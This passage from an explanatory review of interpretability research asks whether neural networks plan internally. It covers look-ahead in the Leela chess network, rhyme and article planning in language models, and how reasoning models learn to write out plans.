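Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour, but the evidence is much weaker than that from Sokoban. An agent could choose between feeding places by a fixed weighting of what it remembers about each, without predicting what would happen on the way. Decoding the agent's future position also depended on an extra training task, in which the network had to report its current position relative to its starting point. When the researchers removed that task and trained agents on reward alone, the decoder did no better than chance, and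 the agents did worse in large arenas.

The researchers also did not report changing the activations to see whether the agents would go somewhere else, so the agents may not use this information to choose where to go.

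## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Chess is more complicated than Sokoban, because an opponent replies to every move and a position typically offers 30 to 40 legal moves. Leela's network learned to copy a search. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, researchers studied it without the external search, both reading and changing its activations.

The network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In the first part of each layer, 24 *attention heads* carry information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares, which set how much the receiving square takes in from the sending one. The second part of the layer processes each square's list separately. After the last layer, the network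 scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

That final step suggested that, if information about the next move sits on the squares involved in it, information about later moves might sit on their squares too.

### Three kinds of evidence

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this idea on chess puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If we count each player's turn as one move, the first move is to g6 and the third is to h4.

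Their first experiment used patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They picked alterations that spoiled the right move but hardly affected the choices of a much weaker chess network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly fail to distinguish the two positions. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activations with those from the altered position at one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage using the log odds of the right move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

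The square where the two positions differed mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. Neither result is surprising, but in the layers between, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares outside these three groups. Those effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

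In the second experiment, the researchers looked for how this information reaches the first move. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often gives a high weight to moving information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they set that single weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

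Other heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, mostly links squares that a rook could travel between. If the third move brings a rook to h4, such heads might help work out what the rook could do from there. The experimenters tested this on puzzles with more than three moves, so that there were later moves to work out. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

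This result is especially useful because the rook has not yet reached h4. A rule based on familiar mating patterns might mark h4 as important, but there would be less need to compute where a rook could move from there.

The third line of evidence came from a probe that predicts where the third move will land. For each square *y*, it calculates

score(*y*) = (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁)

Here *h*ᵧ is the network's list of numbers for square *y*, *h*₁ is its list for the first move's landing square, and *U* and *V* are tables of learned weights. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. On puzzles held back from its training, the probe was right 92% of the time when it read the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

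### How the choice of puzzles limits the claim

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and kept about 22,500. They dropped any puzzle in which the weak network gave one of the player's moves more than a 10% chance, because rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They required Leela's network to give each of the player's moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, since nobody could predict the third move if the second was uncertain.

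These are reasonable ways to find look-ahead if it exists, but we can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has offered. In the remaining 17% of chosen puzzles, the effects were weaker, and cutting the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the others.

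In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined this dependence on the position more closely. He labelled puzzles by the squares their moves land on. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, while in a "123" puzzle all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but mattered less in the other types. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect. Some heads also behaved differently depending on whether checkmate was near.

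Cruz then studied longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely. A probe for the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, had low accuracy but still did better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. So the network seems to have several mechanisms that work in different kinds of position, and its information about moves gets weaker the further ahead they are.

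### Following one line and comparing several

Looking ahead along one line of play is only part of a search. In the knight puzzle, it means finding that the rook can give mate on h4 after the pawn takes on g6. A search would also examine Black's other replies and White's other first moves, and compare where they lead.

The puzzles required little comparison of lines, because the experimenters had selected lines with an obvious reply. They say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Patching the opponent's landing square had little effect when that square differed from the player's. One explanation they offer is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

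Cruz extended this work to 609 puzzles with two promising lines. He reports that the network considers more than one line, and that disrupting the squares involved in one often makes it choose the other. This is evidence of competing options, which a search needs. But the network could hold two options with different strengths and choose the stronger without evaluating the positions they lead to. To test whether it does evaluate them, an experimenter could look for where the network stores the expected result of each line, change one result, and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

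Bush and colleagues found that impossible routes disappeared from the Sokoban network's plans as it computed. No one has traced a similar correction process in Leela's network, which runs through its layers only once for each position.

### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

Researchers can still follow a choice through those layers. Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations to the usual scoring step. To check that these readings made sense, they held a tournament between the layers. The moves were rated 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13, and 2,268 for the complete network.

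But later layers don't always improve the choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Their 8,648 puzzles, described earlier, are all of this kind. They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so it could clearly handle the rest of the line.

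In 45.6% of these puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The right first move is usually a check, a capture or both, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Every other Leela network examined also forgot puzzles.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate in two. The table shows the probability of each of four queen moves at different stages.

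| Read after | Takes on f1 (wins) | Takes on h2 | Moves to c8 | Moves to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Before the first layer, when the squares have not yet exchanged information, the top choice is a rook move with 41% probability. After layer 0, four queen captures share nearly all the probability. The winning move already ranks first, but this probably reflects only a general preference for captures, since the network has had almost no chance to look ahead.

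The move probabilities change little until layer 12. After layer 11, the captures on h2 and g3, which also give check, still have a combined probability of about 30%. After layer 12, their combined probability is below 6%, and the winning capture has risen to 88%. Layer 12 contains the head that carries information back from the third move, so the timing is consistent with look-ahead distinguishing the winning check from the losing ones.

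The last two layers undo this. After layer 13, the winning move still leads, but its probability has fallen to 31%. In the output, the most probable move is the queen's retreat to c8, which loses. Yet when the network evaluates the position after each move, it predicts a 99.8% chance that Black wins after capturing on f1 and a 98.9% chance that Black loses after retreating to c8.

### Whether the look-ahead had failed

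This puzzle raises doubt about whether the network ever solved the forgotten puzzles. A middle layer might rank the right move first only because it tends to rank captures and checks highly. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' experiments, using the forgotten puzzles.

The results followed the same pattern, though the patching and attention effects were somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the puzzle above, cutting the single weight in L12H12 reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead still supported that move in the output, but other influences outweighed it.

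It is harder to establish whether look-ahead was necessary. The experimenters took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other weights. Also cutting a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information may also travel by other routes. Even so, in many of the puzzles a preference for forcing moves might have been enough to put the right move first. The evidence that the network normally uses look-ahead is therefore strong for the collection as a whole but weaker for any single puzzle.

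### The late shift towards safe moves

If look-ahead was working, something else must have changed the network's choice. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last exchange of information between squares, and the choice changed in the final step, which processes each square separately.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of king safety and threats from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, whose programmers had written them by hand. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a measure *c* that its choices would produce:

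Σ *p*(*m*) × Δ*c*(*m*), summed over all legal moves *m*

Here *p*(*m*) is the layer's probability for a move, and Δ*c*(*m*) is the change the move makes to the measure. Suppose an attacking move raises the player's threats by 60 points and a quiet move raises them by 10. A layer that gives the attack 80% and the quiet move 20% scores 50, and a layer with those probabilities swapped scores 20.

Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

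The experimenters then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the network's final preference for a measure. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *N* is the usual size of the activations, they replaced each square's activations *h* with

*h* + *α* · *N* · *v*

A negative *α* makes the preference weaker. The best setting, an *α* of −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with this setting but failed 129 that it had solved before. The experimenters had chosen the setting on those puzzles, so they tested it unchanged on the forgotten puzzles, leaving out 53 that were in both sets. It recovered 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped far less.

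The steering may have recovered the right move by encouraging aggressive play, rather than simply by removing an obstacle. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so any push towards aggressive play should find more solutions. In the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore.

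Sandmann and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how closely each of Stockfish's measures tracks such moves. Measures that track them more closely tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety measures worked better than this relationship predicted. They also steered the network at layer 2 and traced the effect through the later layers. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, as we would expect if the steering mainly weakened a late preference for safety. They haven't shown how the network's weights produce this preference, and they ran the steering experiments on only one network.

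### Containing an algorithm and acting on it

The late preference for safety is generally reasonable. The complete network is almost 600 rating points stronger than the moves read after layer 13, and giving up a queen for a check is a bad idea in most positions. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that training produced a preference that is sensible in typical games but that the network also applies in rare positions where it is wrong.

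A network can therefore contain look-ahead without always choosing the move that look-ahead favours. Someone who found the mechanism and expected the network to play every short mate it detects would make wrong predictions. The queen's retreat also does not show that the network had no information about the mate. Bush and colleagues' third condition, that plans influence behaviour, is a matter of degree here. Look-ahead makes a move more likely, but the network's choice also depends on everything else that affects the move's score.

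In the forgotten puzzles, the network gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. In the queen puzzle, the figures are 1.4% and 99.8%. A search that had followed the winning line and scored its end would have passed the good result back to the starting position, so the low chances before the move suggest that the network did not do this.

Leela's external search does pass results back. The full program found the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine only eight positions, in 92.0% when it could examine 128, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

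## Hidden plans in language models

Leela's network carries no activations over from one position to the next. A language model runs once for each token it writes, but it can read activations from earlier tokens, so it could work something out at the start of a sentence and use it at the end. *Latent planning* is planning that happens in these activations and doesn't appear in the text.

### Why next-word training might reward preparation

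A language model first learns by predicting each token of existing text from the tokens before it. This seems to give it no reason to prepare for anything beyond the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why it does have one. The training program adds up the losses at all the positions in a passage. To predict the tenth token, the model reads activations from the first nine positions, so gradient descent also adjusts the calculations at those positions to help with the tenth. Let *θ*ᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*, and let *ℓ*ⱼ be the loss at position *j*. The total adjustment depends on

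Σ ∂*ℓ*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ, summed over all positions *i* ≤ *j*

The terms with *i* = *j* improve the model's prediction at that position, while those with *i* < *j* favour calculations that will help with later predictions.

Wu and colleagues call calculations *pre-caching* if they are no use at the current position but will help at a later one. The alternative explanation, which they call *breadcrumbs*, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens. For example, after "The chef sharpened her", a representation of cooking helps to predict "knife" now and may help to predict "onions" ten words later. A probe could then recover some information about later words from the activations, even though the model had computed nothing specifically for them.

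Wu and colleagues separated the two by training models without the terms for *i* < *j*, a method they call *myopic* training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training has not shaped them for later use. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

They first made a task in which preparing ahead helps. A two-layer model received a series of random numbers. At some positions it had to repeat the current number, and at others to add up ten sines, one calculated from each of the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can calculate one as each number arrives and add them up later. When 30% of positions called for the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have an error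 of 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model stored each sine in advance.

English text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier activations. Breadcrumbs therefore provided most of the benefit of context. In a family of models with up to 2.8 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network), the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size.

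*LightMTP* (2026), a study of models trained to predict several tokens at once, reports that, at the scale it examined, making later tokens easier to read from the activations eventually made next-token prediction worse. This would not happen if the same features always served both to predict the next token and to prepare for later ones, so shared features can't be the whole explanation in those models. However, their training explicitly rewarded look-ahead, and ordinary training does not.

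### The rabbit at the line break

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts the last word of the second. A model could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, writes couplets. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name. They then traced which features increased the activity of which others, and tested the results by intervening on the original model.

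Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features, which in turn activated the features for these two words. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

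When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead. The wording earlier in the line changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". With "habit" as the target, the model dropped the comparison.

The researchers also added features for a target word from another poem, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break, so the features don't just make a word more likely wherever they are added.

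This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses an ending early and writes towards it, but it is unclear how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their copy of the model lacked the right features or because the model had made no plan. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

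Planning usually also involves comparing the results of different options. The model had two candidate endings, but no experiment showed it comparing the lines that each would lead to. Evaluation is again the hardest to establish of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for the Sokoban network.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference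 to the model's own activations.

When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common line endings, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd results, such as a mouse in the house of a cat. The intervention is better evidence of a plan than these descriptions, which can include false details.

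### Forward and backward planning

Since a successful probe is not enough to establish a plan, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two conditions, both of which an experimenter can test by intervention:

- **Forward planning.** The model has a representation of a particular word or concept that causes it to write that word later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one.

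Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

English articles provide a simple case that needs both. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". It has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, and the right choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen traced the following steps in Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba:

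1. The description of the job activates features for "accountant" at the word "is".
2. These activate features that favour writing "accountant".
3. Those features activate others that favour writing "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

All five models tested, which came from the same family, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. This is weak evidence of planning, because "a" is much more common than "an" and a model could get these cases right by defaulting to the more common word. In the cases that called for "an", which are a better test, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Accuracy rose through the 4-billion and 8-billion models, but only the 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80% of these cases.

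Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The smaller models therefore had parts of the same mechanism, but it was often too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

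One of two simpler explanations for these results is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned-word features while holding all the others fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through the features in between.

The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word and simply begin to write it. But similar features also appeared in a task where some dogs leave and the model has to write "is 1" or "are" with a larger number, depending on how many remain, and a model is unlikely to store "is 1" as a single word. Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so arithmetic wasn't what limited them.

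Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that even models with 1 to 3 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an" by forecasting the next word. They trained a classifier only on words whose spelling correctly shows whether they begin with a vowel sound. It also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". They then made artificial words that differed only along the classifier's direction and put them into Chinese sentences for the models to translate. Moving a word along that direction shifted the models from "a" towards "an".

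Small models probably did better here because the noun was already in the sentence, whereas in Hanna and Ameisen's task the model first had to find a noun that fitted a description. The models also came from different families or versions, so size may not explain the whole difference. In both studies, the plan covers only a word or two, far less than a line of poetry.

### Couplets in smaller models

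Hanna and Ameisen also gave their Qwen models 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a full rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted. But the mechanism they traced was mostly different from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The larger models began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

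Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those for a different rhyme. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the representation passed the forward test. The words before the rhyme also changed, but that might have been a side effect of the intervention. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered line and the original one, and had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered words did not make that rhyme any more likely than the original words did.

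The researchers did find signs of planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, features for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features while models were continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase rather than just the word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They examined 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. Suppose we want to change the rhyme from "pain" to "sick". The researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme with each word and calculated

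*s* = 1.5 × (average for "sick" − average for "pain")

They added *s* to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a clear effect only in Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

They also tested whether the models prepare for the rhyme earlier in the second line. One model followed a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", and had the model finish what was left. If the line had been written to end in "trick", the model should produce a word with that rhyme more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as often, which suggests that steering had changed the preparation as well as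 the last word.

### One word or the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text a model holds the coming rhyme. They tested fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the tokens just after it. The rhyme word was about eight tokens away. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so the models had collected information about the rhyme in particular.

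Ma and Rui then used patching to find out whether the models relied on this information. They wrote pairs of opening lines with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They replaced a model's activations on one line with its activations on the other, at either the last word or the line break, and counted how often the rhyme changed to match. The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer of several models.

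| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme at the line break. Patching a single layer there changed the rhyme in 63% of cases at best (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the researchers used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each.

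In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word at a single layer changed the rhyme up to about layer 30. At later layers it had little effect, and patching the line break changed the rhyme instead. Ma and Rui acknowledge that a rhyme inserted at the line break might affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use that position. But patching the last word has little effect after layer 30, which suggests that the rhyme information has moved elsewhere by then.

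Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The researchers changed the activations at the last word only and recorded what each head would then send to the line break. When they put the recorded outputs of these five heads into an otherwise unaltered run, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when they replaced everything in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

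The two studies agree on much of the evidence but differ on what counts as a plan. Both found that interventions at the last word work in many models, and that Gemma-3-27B also responds to them at the line break. When Ma and Rui used steering instead of patching, they got the same pattern in their three largest models.

Maar and colleagues count a representation at the last word of a line as forward planning if changing it alters the later rhyme. Ma and Rui think the model may simply be looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in the activations is much like replacing it in the text, and a model that improvised its whole next line would still change the rhyme in response. Ma and Rui are right that the last-word result can't distinguish planning from looking back. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning because there is no rhyming word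 at that position.

But Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it led up to the new one. So even their result for Gemma-3-27B is evidence only of forward planning. The test in which Maar and colleagues deleted the first line is better evidence of backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's method can also explain their negative result on that point. They left the first line in place, so their models could get a rhyme from it whatever words came before the gap. That could hide a small amount of preparation, which deleting the first line would reveal. The deletion test also counts preparation that begins just before the last word, as in "in the night". Together, the results suggest that many small models prepare for a rhyme towards the end of a line, but that few choose it before the line begins.

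Maar and colleagues examined Gemma-2-9B more closely, and their results support part of this account. Two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affected word choice only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, changing just these two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering.

### Planning in one task and improvising in the next

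Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a feature as part of a plan only if it favours a particular later token and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. If a feature favours a token but matters only just before the model writes it, they count the model as improvising.

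They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features passed the test. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to", combined at the last moment to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two models can therefore complete a couplet with a good rhyme even if only one of them planned it.

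The same small model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, 13 were classed by this method as planning and 11 as improvisation, while the rest were unclear. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The programming language Python counts from 0, so the instruction to sort by the second item contains the number 1. The model had to write a comma before this instruction. Suppressing features for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

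At least one of the other cases is less convincing. The task was to find a number in a mathematical series, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at "find" can't depend on the words after it, which state what the program should find. A feature there may affect the answer but can't represent a plan for that particular formula.

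Further training seems to improve such plans rather than create them. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the series task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a misleading minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

### How far ahead the information reaches

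Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations before it starts writing are related to its activations at each later token. They trained small models for the purpose, compressed blocks of activations into short codes, and calculated the *mutual information* between the codes:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))], summed over all pairs of codes

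The result is zero if the codes are unrelated, and it grows as knowing one makes the other easier to predict.

In a model that had learned an artificial grammar, the relationship faded quickly, dropping to about a fifth of its original strength by the tenth token after the first. It lasted much longer when the task was to write a path through a network of numbered points, where the first step is right only if it leads to the goal. On short paths, the early activations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

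The researchers also gave the models networks with two correct paths and an incorrect one. When a model wrote one correct path, they compared how strongly its early activations were related to each of the other two. In models trained in the ordinary way to predict one token at a time, the relationship was 7.6 times as strong for the unused correct path as for the incorrect one on short paths, but only 1.45 times as strong on longer paths.

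This might mean that the model considered both correct paths before choosing. But *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such signals, points out that a hidden state may reveal valid alternatives for other reasons. The model might have encoded how the points are connected without working out where each path leads, or the decoder that reads the state might itself have learned to reconstruct the path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' method avoids a conventional probe, but it still measures only a statistical relationship. They did not test whether changing the information about the unused path would change the model's choice.

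Their results show that a planning horizon measured on one task needn't apply to another. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that such studies do not establish how far ahead a model represents the events of a story, which has no fixed rhyme or goal for a probe to detect.

### Larger models and different training

Most of the models in these experiments are small. Hanna and Ameisen traced features in models of up to 14 billion parameters, Maar and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion, and Ma and Rui up to 70 billion. The two Claude models are exceptions. They are commercial products, and their developer can examine their internals. The poetry experiment on Opus 4.6 used a single couplet. Much larger models are now in use, and we can't infer from small models how far ahead the larger ones plan.

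Several of the trends suggest that larger models will plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a different way of preparing for each kind of ending. If so, a model would learn to plan only after using up easier ways to reduce its loss, and would start with common cases such as "an accountant". But size alone is not enough. Llama-3 70B did not use the rhyme at the line break, but the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did, and Ma and Rui don't know why.

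Hanna and Ameisen think reinforcement learning on a model's own output could put more pressure on it to plan than training on existing text does. When a model learns from existing text, it is given the correct earlier words even if it would have predicted others. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict the noun, so its mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote. Researchers could test the idea by running the same couplet experiments on one model before and after reinforcement learning.

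## Plans that language models write out

Most hidden plans that researchers have found in language models cover only a phrase or a line of verse. A model can also write out the steps of a plan and read them as it continues. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering, may write pages of steps.

### How models learn to write plans

People write recipes, proofs, itineraries and repair manuals, so a model that learns to predict human text also learns to write plans. At this stage the plans are imitations, and they may closely resemble human plans but still not work. For example, a wedding plan may have the florist arrive before the venue opens.

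Reinforcement learning then favours text that leads to correct answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1:

1. The model receives a problem with an answer that a program can check.
2. It writes several attempts, each with some working and an answer.
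3. The program checks the answers.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that text like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely, and text like that in the others less likely.

The program selects attempts by their results without checking the working, like the technician who kept whichever list got the robot further. If attempts that include a search for mistakes reach correct answers more often, training will make such searches more common, even if nobody asked for them. Training can also strengthen habits that accompany success without causing it. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that R1's training encouraged longer text by giving every token in an attempt an equal share of the reward. On that view, longer working is not in itself a sign of better reasoning.

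### What writing adds to a single pass

Suppose a network has 40 layers, and each layer can extend the map searcher's numbering of a maze by one step. In one pass, the network could number squares up to 40 steps from the entrance, so it would miss an exit 200 steps away. If it writes the numbers down, each new token starts another pass that can read the earlier tokens, and the numbering can continue as long as there is room for text.

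The text also gives the model a record of what it has tried and lets it apply the same test to one option after another. The model can't erase a wrong turn, but it can write that a route is blocked and continue from an earlier junction. In Dennett's terms this is Gregorian, because the model uses words as tools.

Writing helps with some parts of planning more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions to eleven models with up to 27 billion parameters. Two abilities explained most of the pattern in the scores. One is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. The other is judging whether a state can be reached at all, and what every successful plan must pass through. The formula that fitted best was

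*p* = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

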